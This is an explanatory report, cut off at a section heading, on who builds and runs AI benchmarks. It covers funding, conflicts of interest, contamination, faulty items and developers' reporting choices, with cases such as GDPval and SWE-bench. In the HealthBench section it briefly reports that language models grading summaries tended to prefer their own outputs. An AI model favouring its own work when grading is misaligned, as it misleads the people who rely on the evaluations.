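# Who Builds and Runs AI Evaluations: Benchmark Makers, Independent Evaluators, Their Funding and Their Conflicts of Interest

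## What is an AI benchmark, and who takes part in an evaluation?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It might contain a few hundred chemistry questions, or a collection of bugs in real software for a model to fix. The companies and institutes that train models (developers) quote benchmark scores when they release a new model. Organisations that use somebody else's model in their products (deployers) consult the scores when choosing one, and regulators, investors and journalists read them too. Universities, developers, data-labelling companies, nonprofit groups, commercial testing firms and governments all build benchmarks, and several of them have a stake in the scores.

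Benchmarking is older than today's language models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes the method as splitting the data in two, letting model builders do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition in which a benchmark combines data, a scoring rule and a claim about which ability the two together represent. That claim can be false even when the data and the arithmetic are correct.

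### One question, from draft to headline

Suppose a hospital pharmacist writes a question for a 200-question benchmark on medicine doses. A child weighs 18 kg, the doctor prescribes 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. How many millilitres make one dose? A second pharmacist checks the answer (270 mg, at 24 mg per millilitre, is 11.25 ml). The benchmark's builders then add the question to a held-out set, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

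The evaluator is whoever runs a test on a model and reports the result. The evaluator loads the 200 items into a harness, the software that gives tasks to a model, supplies its tools and scores its answers. The harness sends the question through the model's API (the paid online interface for outsiders), with an instruction to end the answer with a number. The model's answer is that 11 ml is about right. This scores zero if the rule demands an exact match, but gets the point if the rule allows a little rounding.

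Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the harness runs this one five times, and three of the five replies pass. The item scores 0.6 if the evaluator averages the attempts, or 1 if one success in five is enough. Across all items, the model scores 82%. It ranks first on a leaderboard, a published ranking of models by score, where the fifth-placed model has 79%. A headline then describes it as the best AI yet at dosing medicines.

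By this point, results on 200 arithmetic problems are being presented as a claim about a clinical skill. The lead is also small enough that chance could explain it. If the two results are treated as separate samples of 200 questions each, the gap would have to reach about eight points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Contamination and saturation can also make a benchmark score less useful. Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model may simply recite 11.25. Saturation means that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

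### The stages of a benchmark's life

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It addresses deployers, developers and outside evaluators, since any of them may do this work. An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer runs it and third-party if someone outside the developer does. These steps start from an existing benchmark, which someone also has to build, maintain and eventually withdraw.

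Building a benchmark starts with deciding what to measure, and that choice can introduce bias without any dishonesty. A company whose model is strong at code and weak at conversation can publish an excellent coding test. Whoever chooses the subject usually chooses the name too, and the name can become widely known. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that people use a few influential datasets to support claims far beyond the tasks in them. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Convenience also affects what gets measured. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European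 Union, warns that automatic scoring favours abilities a machine can mark. In the invented benchmark, a dose in millilitres is easy to mark. It is harder to mark whether the model notices that the child already takes another medicine containing paracetamol, which probably matters more.

Subject experts, contractors and paid annotators write a benchmark's items, and ideally other people check them. A biased builder could test draft items on a rival's model and keep the ones it fails, or let a favoured developer see the answers. Builders also make mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, reports an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and 40% for the fourth. So when it combines benchmarks into an index, it treats a raw score of 57% on those first three tiers as a perfect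 score. When a benchmark has this many errors, the people who correct them have real influence over the ranking.

Safety tests may have no agreed answer to check against. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build such tests. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, and that getting the experts' labels close enough together took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Other interviewees saw the disagreement as information about a subjective matter. Five interviews are too few to show how common either view is. Where experts disagree, whoever settles the labels sets the standard, so a developer that does this for its own safety test partly determines its own result.

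Whoever runs a benchmark has to choose many settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* sorts them into benchmark setup, such as the prompt and the scoring method, and model access, such as which company's servers run the model. Even an established test can be run in different ways. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that they differed in their prompts and in temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The International Network adds that the same model may have significantly different capabilities depending on the provider, and that more reasoning effort generally raises both scores and costs. A biased evaluator could therefore favor one model without falsifying anything, by running it at maximum effort with a prompt refined over weeks and running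 its rival on default settings. Anyone who repeated the runs would get roughly the same scores.

As a partial defence, the guidance recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one part of the benchmark, typically 70–80% of the items, and report the score only from the rest. For the dosing benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions and a wider margin of error, which is a serious drawback for small benchmarks.

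Publication is the stage of an evaluation that has changed most, and the one at which an evaluator can leave out a bad result, a strong competitor or the number of attempts. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the main way to justify new methods in machine learning. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two landmarks, a 1987 speech-recognition test by the US defence research agency DARPA and the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which an eight-layer neural network beat the other programs at classifying images. Researchers reported such results in peer-reviewed papers, where a reviewer could ask for a missing comparison. Today the headline number for a leading model usually appears first in the developer's announcement or system card, the document on tests and risks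 published with a model, and the developer chooses which benchmarks to include. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 broadly similar reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

Someone then has to maintain the benchmark by correcting faulty items, replacing leaked ones and keeping the harness working. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, includes questions about who is responsible for maintenance, how users can report problems and what events should trigger a review. Builders often lack the information to answer these questions well. One person Li and colleagues interviewed had put a benchmark on a public sharing site and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether any developer used it. Maintenance can also quietly introduce bias if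 a maintainer investigates only the questions that a favoured model gets wrong. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends version control so that nobody compares scores from before and after a correction.

Benchmarks now become outdated quickly. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimated that most last months before saturating, and very good ones a year or two. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They defined a saturation index as exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classed as high or very high saturation.

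That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it uses the square root of that number, so the 200 dosing questions count as about 14. This gives them an index of 0.96, which is very high, while counting all 200 gives 0.56, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts across their whole sample, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, but the order of the benchmarks barely changed, so the ordering is more reliable than the figure of 29. Their finding that secret test questions did not delay saturation is weaker still, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They also disclose that some members of their research coalition, including coauthors, had contributed to models or reported evaluations in the study.

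There is no settled procedure for retiring a benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* recommends that builders plan for retirement from the start, because they know the test best, and that outside bodies such as government authorities or scientific panels enforce it. Developers have a stake in the decision, since those that rank high on an outdated test have reason to keep citing it, while those that rank lower have reason to call it obsolete.

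### Six kinds of actor

Scores matter because people act on them, and their actions change what developers build and what evaluators test next. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps this feedback loop using six kinds of actor, as groundwork for a computer simulation. It describes what evaluators do but not what they can see, which is a model's answers and whatever else the developer gives them access to.

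| Actor | What it can observe | How it reacts to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own user data, internal tests and sales; public scores, rivals' results, press coverage, policy | Release models and adjust training |
| Evaluators | Models' answers to their tests, within the access they have | Publish scores, design new benchmarks, retire old ones |
| Consumers, from individuals to deployers | Leaderboards, news, their own experience | Adopt a model or switch to another |
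| Regulators | Public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports, press coverage | Require tests or disclosure, issue voluntary guidance |
| Funders | Scores, market adoption, the mood of the press, past incidents | Move capital towards high scorers |
| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents, regulators' actions | Choose which of these to cover |

The parties in the table have very unequal access to information. Only developers see inside their own operations, and Li and colleagues found that their industry interviewees relied on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, user logs and user feedback for safety decisions, rather than published benchmarks. Everyone further down the table relies much more on public scores. Dave and colleagues compare consumers to buyers of a credence good, an economist's term for a product whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using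 it, such as a car repair. Regulators cannot directly observe what a model can do or how well it serves its users.

Reactions to scores also influence how developers train their models, even when the benchmark is well made. Money goes to high scorers, which makes a high score more valuable and gives developers more reason to train towards the test.

The map sorts roles, and one organisation can fill several. A developer, for example, may write benchmarks, run them on its rivals' models and invest in other companies. The map also has no row for the people who write and label the questions, who often work for low and unstable pay. Branford and Kraft count them among the essential parties.

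### Three senses of independence

People use "independent" to mean different things when they describe an evaluator. It can mean that the evaluator's money comes from somewhere other than the developer being tested. It can refer to control of access, which covers both whether the evaluator can use the model without the developer's permission and whether it can keep the developer away from the test. It can also mean that the evaluator alone decides what to publish.

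A university team might run the dosing benchmark on a public research grant, with no money from any developer. To test a model before release, it would still need the developer's consent, and the developer might offer two weeks of access on condition that it can approve the write-up. The team would then be financially independent but rely on the developer for access and for permission to publish. A commercial laboratory might instead bill the developer for the same test, under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. It would be free to publish but rely on the developer for income. It is not obvious which of the two deserves more trust, and labelling both their reports "independent" would not help readers decide.

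Real arrangements are just as mixed. NIST (2026) describes a new government programme that runs models on unseen data inside a closed environment. This gives the agency firm control over the test, but participation is voluntary, so it can test only the models that somebody submits. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI and the benchmark's maker kept their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. The deal therefore involved money, access and publication. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of evaluation, but their evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. The deal gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on the questions, and they offer no evidence that it did.

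Evaluators have begun to write their own terms for independent work. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed a set of minimum conditions. Dave and colleagues' one-line summary says they cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal, which means an evaluator with a conflict of interest steps aside.

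## Who builds benchmarks, and what leads universities to build them?

More of the people who create prominent benchmarks now work at companies than at universities. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. It lists the 231 benchmarks in them and records where each benchmark's authors worked.

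| Benchmarks | Authors in industry | Authors in academia | Authors at nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 39.0% | 10.1% |
| All, new in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% | 6.8% |
| In Western developers' announcements | 52.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% |
| In Western developers' announcements, new in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% | 7.4% |
| In Chinese developers' announcements | 42.6% | 42.8% | 14.7% |
| In Chinese developers' announcements, new in 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% | 8.3% |

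Governments employed only 0.4% of the authors. The other sectors overlap, since about 8% of the authors had more than one affiliation, and about a fifth of those were affiliated with both a university and a company.

These figures are shares of authors rather than benchmarks, so one paper with hundreds of authors, such as the one for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, can outweigh dozens of papers with five authors each. Baack and colleagues also describe a shift from academia to industry, but one year of announcements can't show that. Their sample includes only the older benchmarks that developers still mentioned in 2025, and academic tests may have lasted better than corporate ones. They left out system cards. They also disclose that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, whose models are in the study.

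Most of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%), were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single announcement. In 36 cases the developer had helped to make the benchmark it was reporting, so at least 110 of the 146 were built by somebody else. A buyer cannot use a test that only one developer reports to compare two companies' models unless a third party runs it on both. The public attention a university group's benchmark gets may depend on what one company chooses to include in a product launch, even if no money changes hands. The test developers mentioned most was AIME 2025, a mathematics contest written for American school pupils, not for AI. It appeared in just under half of the announcements that cited any benchmark.

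### How concentrated is the influence?

A few institutions already accounted for much of the dataset use in machine learning before chatbots became popular. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues analysed 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets recorded in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets. They credited each use to the institution of the dataset's last author, who is usually the senior researcher. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, had risen above 0.80 across institutions.

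The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, measures how unequally a total is divided. It is the average difference between two members of a group, divided by twice the group's mean. Zero means equal shares, and a value near 1 means one member has almost everything. If four laboratories' datasets have been used 1, 1, 1 and 17 times, the average difference is 8 and the mean is 5, so the coefficient is 0.8. For comparison, Koch and colleagues quote income coefficients of 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.

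Their explanation is that well-known datasets attract more use because they are well known. A good result on a dataset that reviewers recognise is easier to publish, so researchers choose a famous one even when another would suit the problem better. Only 7.49% of the papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. The catalogue covers training data as well as test data, so it is only a rough guide to who controlled the tests.

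Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, looked at language-model benchmarks in particular. They started from a registry of 248 benchmarks kept by the software company Evidently AI, of which 134 met their conditions of a public paper, code and data under an open licence. They gave each benchmark an authority score:

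authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

Stars are bookmarks that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institutions behind a benchmark share its score equally. In natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 500 stars scores about 6.91 + 1.55 = 8.46, and if its authors come from three institutions, each receives 2.82.

Because the formula uses logarithms, ten times as many citations would add only 2.3 points to that score, while two minor benchmarks with 100 citations each and no stars would together score 9.2. The formula therefore favours an institution that publishes many benchmarks over one that publishes a single widely used test.

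By this measure, the leading institution of the 424 held 31% of all authority, the top three held about 49% and the top ten held more than 60%. Google had the most connections in the study's network of benchmarks, authors and institutions, followed by Microsoft and Stanford University. The United States, China and the United Kingdom together produced 83% of the benchmarks.

Influence is clearly concentrated in this sample, but how strongly is uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for authority. Their chart of benchmarks by country shows 0.889, while their test of whether a benchmark's age changes the results starts from 0.675. The shares of the top ten institutions alone imply a coefficient of at least about 0.58. The team obtained affiliations by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a paper's title and year and asking where each author worked, so a wrong answer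 credits the wrong institution. The registry's preference for open, well-documented projects also favours work in English. Google's charity, Google.org, partly funded the research, and the team states that its funders had no role in the study.

Cebrian and colleagues used a simple simulation to explore what might spread influence more widely among benchmarks. At each of 10,000 steps, a new evaluator either publishes a new benchmark, with a small probability, or picks an existing one, preferring popular benchmarks but avoiding overused ones. If nobody adds benchmarks, one ends up with nearly all the attention. Once the chance of a new benchmark exceeds about one in 10,000 per step, the sum of the squared shares of attention falls below 0.2, roughly the level of five equally popular benchmarks. In both cases, making evaluators more averse to overused benchmarks changes little.

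That threshold amounts to about one new benchmark per simulation run. One extra benchmark cannot cause such a fall by itself, so the result presumably depends on the simulation's starting conditions. In the real data, the study found no statistically significant change in concentration, even though builders have released many benchmarks since 2021. The simulation and the data may differ partly because the simulation tracks benchmarks while the data track institutions, and a leading institution can publish many of the new benchmarks itself.

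Some concentration is useful, because nobody could compare results if every laboratory used its own tests, as laboratories came fairly close to doing in their 2025 announcements. Koch and colleagues add that a rich institution can pay once to collect and label data that poorer groups then use, and that many people have to work with a test before the field can tell whether it is any good. The drawback is that a few institutions influence what everyone else works on. Four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets in the Koch study were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

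### Why academics write benchmarks

Citations are an academic's main reward for building a benchmark. Anyone who reports a score on it normally cites the paper that introduced it, so a popular benchmark keeps collecting citations for as long as people use it. According to Cebrian and colleagues, benchmarks introduced after 2021 gain citations faster than earlier ones did, and more than 1,800 researchers had helped write at least one by early 2025.

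Benchmarks also suit universities because most universities cannot afford to train a leading model. Branford and Kraft argue that as competitive systems become more expensive, the prestige and citations that come with top scores go increasingly to laboratories with industry money. Building a benchmark is one of the ways an academic group can still influence what those laboratories do. It is cheaper than training a model, though a large benchmark still takes a lot of skilled labour.

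Building benchmarks did not always help an academic career. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field undervalued careful work on datasets compared with new algorithms. That year NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because such work often did not fit among papers on algorithms. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions grew exponentially for three years and then more slowly, from 1,820 to 1,995 in 2025. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers (NeurIPS, 2026), and the NeurIPS call for 2025 lists best paper awards in the track for every year from 2021 to 2024. A benchmark can therefore help a young researcher's record as much as a new algorithm can.

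A conference can reward only the paper it receives at submission, and its rules can improve what authors hand in. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) requires authors to supply responsible-AI information about a dataset, preferably in a machine-readable file, and warns that submissions without it will be flagged during review. Checking documentation is easier than checking whether a test measures the right thing. In the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their authors intended.

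Koch and colleagues welcomed the new track but doubted it would be enough. Having researchers everywhere write more benchmarks changes little if the field keeps using those from a dozen institutions. They wanted substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to build good datasets, so that their tests could compete for use as well as publication.

### After publication

Maintaining a benchmark brings far less academic credit than publishing it. Someone who spends a month correcting 40 bad questions makes every later score more accurate, but has nothing new to publish and gets no extra citations. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes a similar problem in the neighbouring field of software engineering research. It found that work on replication or shared infrastructure may not lead to papers in top venues or count towards promotion at a university. Small groups do this work, which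 benefits everybody. Benchmark maintainers probably face the same incentives, though the paper did not study them.

Researchers can get credit for repairing a benchmark when the repair becomes a paper of its own. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues, a Stanford team, developed a way to find faulty questions and tried it on nine widely used benchmarks. They write that builders rarely revise a benchmark after release and that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically revised seven of the nine.

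The method looks for questions with unexpected patterns of right and wrong answers across models. If a benchmark's total score reflects a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. When weak models pass a question and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues collected answers from 40 to 91 models for each benchmark. For each pair of questions, they calculated a tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two right-or-wrong results depend on the same underlying skill. They gave reviewers the 50 questions in each benchmark that had the lowest average correlation with the rest.

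In the benchmark where this worked best, reviewers found faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). That rate applies only to flagged questions, not to the whole benchmark. The method can also flag a sound question if it needs a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test. Often, very few people reviewed the flagged questions. For example, one Thai speaker reviewed those from the Thai exam, and one of the original authors reviewed those from a safety benchmark.

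Most of the faults are mundane. Software that read the Thai exam from images misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from a multiple-choice question. In some questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, somebody had cut the answer options from five to four and dropped the right one. Other medical questions referred to a missing picture.

Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found faults in about 30. In roughly 28 of those, the fault lay in the automatic grading rather than the question or answer key. The grader marked $7 as correct and $7.00 as wrong, for example. The results came from HELM, Stanford's own testing platform, so the people who wrote the questions were not to blame for most of the faults. Such errors can greatly affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the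 bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

Identifying suspect questions in a set of 1,000 now takes about a minute, once enough models have been run on them. The team recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Getting people to act on the flagged questions is harder. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, the project's co-leader Sanmi Koyejo says most benchmark builders agree that tests should be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. The article also overstates the paper's finding by saying that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, when the paper's figure of about 5% refers to the questions in GSM8K.

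Withdrawing a dataset may not stop people from using it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that its makers took down in June 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported on it. Copies and derivatives remained freely available, and researchers kept publishing work that used them. Two of the eight leading face-recognition datasets that Koch and colleagues examined had also been retracted. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found no standard procedure for retiring datasets.

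Academic benchmarks are hard to maintain partly because doctoral students do much of the work and leave after a few years, often for a company. The supervisor then has to find a successor, or the former student keeps fixing bugs unpaid, or nobody fixes them. There are no good figures on how often each of these happens. A former student who joins an AI developer may still have the answers to the benchmark's held-out test set, which is a conflict of interest that the original paper could not have disclosed.

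A few projects become companies instead. Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, started at Berkeley and later became a company. A company can pay permanent staff to maintain a test, so the work doesn't stop when students leave. But it also needs revenue, and its most likely customers are often the developers whose models it ranks.

### What universities do that companies often do not

Academics have good reason to release their data, since a test that others cannot run earns no citations. A company may gain more by keeping its questions private. Truong and colleagues released their code and data, so a benchmark's owner can check the disputed questions one by one. Baack and colleagues published their whole dataset of announcements, so readers can count the authors differently. Publishing questions risks contamination, though, and a university seldom has the staff to keep replacing them.

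Universities can also build benchmarks on subjects that don't help sell a product. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tested for bias or safety. The study excluded system cards, where developers often report such tests, so this finding covers only what they advertise. Among the 134 open benchmarks that Cebrian and colleagues selected, 13 dealt with fairness or bias and 4 with toxic language. These may not all have come from universities, but they show that people build the kinds of tests that developers leave out of product announcements.

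Languages with little digital text are another example. Branford and Kraft write that researchers are working more on systems for these languages, but that tests made specifically for them get little attention. The better-known multilingual benchmarks are usually translations or adaptations of English ones. Academic freedom only partly solves this problem, because researchers who depend on citations also have reason to prefer subjects that large laboratories care about.

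Criticism of the tests is probably the most distinctive academic contribution, and universities sometimes reward it. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reports that the study by Koch and colleagues won a best paper award in the new NeurIPS track. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and made evaluation a subject of study in itself. The call for papers now explicitly includes auditing and stress-testing, which gives researchers who find faults in other people's benchmarks somewhere to publish.

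Some of this criticism comes from people with ties to developers. The award-winning study had four authors, two of whom worked at Google, and Koyejo acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google alongside public and charitable money. Such ties are a reason to read the work carefully, but here they did not prevent findings that were awkward for the industry.

It is harder to tell whether developers take any notice of criticism. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published studies directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the report, and infer that criticism hardly affects popularity. This evidence is weak because the benchmark only came out in January 2025 and the months after the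 report made up nearly half of the year, so mentions might have risen just as much, or more, without the report. A better test would compare Humanity's Last Exam with a similar new benchmark that nobody had criticised.

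## Why do AI developers write tests for their own and rival models?

Developers need tests to tell whether a training run worked, which candidate model to release, and whether a model has become capable enough to need stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the last of these as a reason for the company's work on coding tests, because its safety rules treated skill at software tasks as a key part of one risk level.

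Developers can also build tests that few universities could, because they can pay experts, run a model thousands of times, and see in their users' requests where models fail. If they publish the test, they also choose what it covers, how to score it, when to release the results and which rival models to include in the chart. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine criteria for deciding who should build a test. It lists companies' conflicts of interest among the main difficulties, along with the information and skill that the work demands. Developers usually have the most of both, so excluding them would remove the conflict but make the tests significantly worse.

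### GDPval: a rival in first place

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck from a client's files. People with an average of 14 years' experience in the 44 occupations covered wrote its 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task went through about five human reviews. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

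For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Across the seven models it tested, that comes to almost 14,000 comparisons, or about seven years of full-time work for one person if graders did each one separately.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first at launch, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human expert's or better. It did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. The ranking therefore depended partly on OpenAI's decision to let graders weigh everything a client might care about. If graders had considered only whether the calculations were correct and the instructions were followed, GPT-5 might have come first.

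The models also had different tools. OpenAI ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to give it access to a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search, a code interpreter and extra software libraries. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes mentioned its own name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

OpenAI released the instructions and files for 220 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. Outsiders can use its automatic grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Outsiders can't repeat the main result without hiring their own graders.

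### HealthBench: doctors write the criteria, a model applies them

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests answers to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose the criteria for one conversation give 8 points for sending the user to an emergency department, give 4 for asking about other medicines, and deduct 6 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that sends the user to an emergency department but suggests an unsafe dose and doesn't ask about other medicines earns 2 of the 12 available points, or 17%.

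OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. At launch, OpenAI's o3 led with 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%. It is reasonable to worry about one OpenAI model grading a test on which another came first, since Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models grading summaries tended to prefer their own. But o3 and GPT-4.1 are different models, and specific criteria leave less room for preference than a general question about quality. OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1's decisions agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agree with one another.

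HealthBench is easier to check than GDPval because OpenAI released the conversations, criteria and code. Anyone can have a rival company's model grade the same replies and see whether o3 still scores highest.

### SWE-bench: adopting a test, then abandoning it

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in 2023, using real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix makes the project's hidden tests succeed without breaking anything else.

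Some of those hidden tests rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers widely used it when announcing new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI ran o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and 59.4% had serious faults. One hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, although the bug report never mentioned that name.

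The contamination affected several companies' models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce parts of some reports or repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so it solved at least about 50 of the 82. The model may have memorized them or guessed the unstated requirements well, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict about what counts as nearly impossible.

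OpenAI audited problems that its own model, o3, had trouble with, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. Tests that accept a bad fix would mostly be among the problems o3 passed, which OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test from the data-labelling company Scale AI. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time the audit screened the whole public set and did find tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks.

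The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's retraction to 8 July 2026, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing could look convenient, but *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the complaint. It describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post's writer had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply, whereas OpenAI's withdrawal made the news. A large developer can do a great deal to end the use of a benchmark, even one it doesn't own.

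### Changing the comparison without changing the test

Scores on SWE-bench Verified also depend on how the test is run. In August 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5 with a score of 74.9%, just after Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 problems because their reference solutions did not run reliably on its machines, while Anthropic used all 500.

| How the 23 omitted problems count | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
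|---|---|---|
| Left out of GPT-5's score, as OpenAI reported it | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| Counted as failures for GPT-5 | 71.5% | 74.5% |

Counting all 23 problems as failures is too harsh, since GPT-5 would probably have solved some of them on a working machine. It needed to solve about 15 of them to match Claude. The 0.4-point lead could easily have been due to chance, but it gave OpenAI's model the higher score.

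The number of attempts can matter more. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% for ordinary single attempts and 82.0% for a setup with more computing power. In that setup, the model wrote several fixes in parallel, the system discarded those that broke existing tests, and another model picked the best of the rest. The 4.8-point difference is nearly as large as the rise in the best published score over the following months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which OpenAI described as six months of progress. Anthropic labelled both figures, so readers of the notes were not misled, but a reader who sees only 82.0% beside a rival's single-attempt score gets the wrong impression.

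Developers know their own models best, and this alone can tilt a comparison. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, which raised its win rate by five percentage points. They reported this result as a separate experiment. They did not write a comparable prompt for Claude, Gemini or Grok, whose most common failure was not following instructions.

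Developers can also change what a score is supposed to mean. Baack and colleagues, who described benchmarks in product announcements as "flexible narrative devices", found that different developers presented the same benchmarks as tests of different abilities.

### Perplexity: an argument over a yardstick

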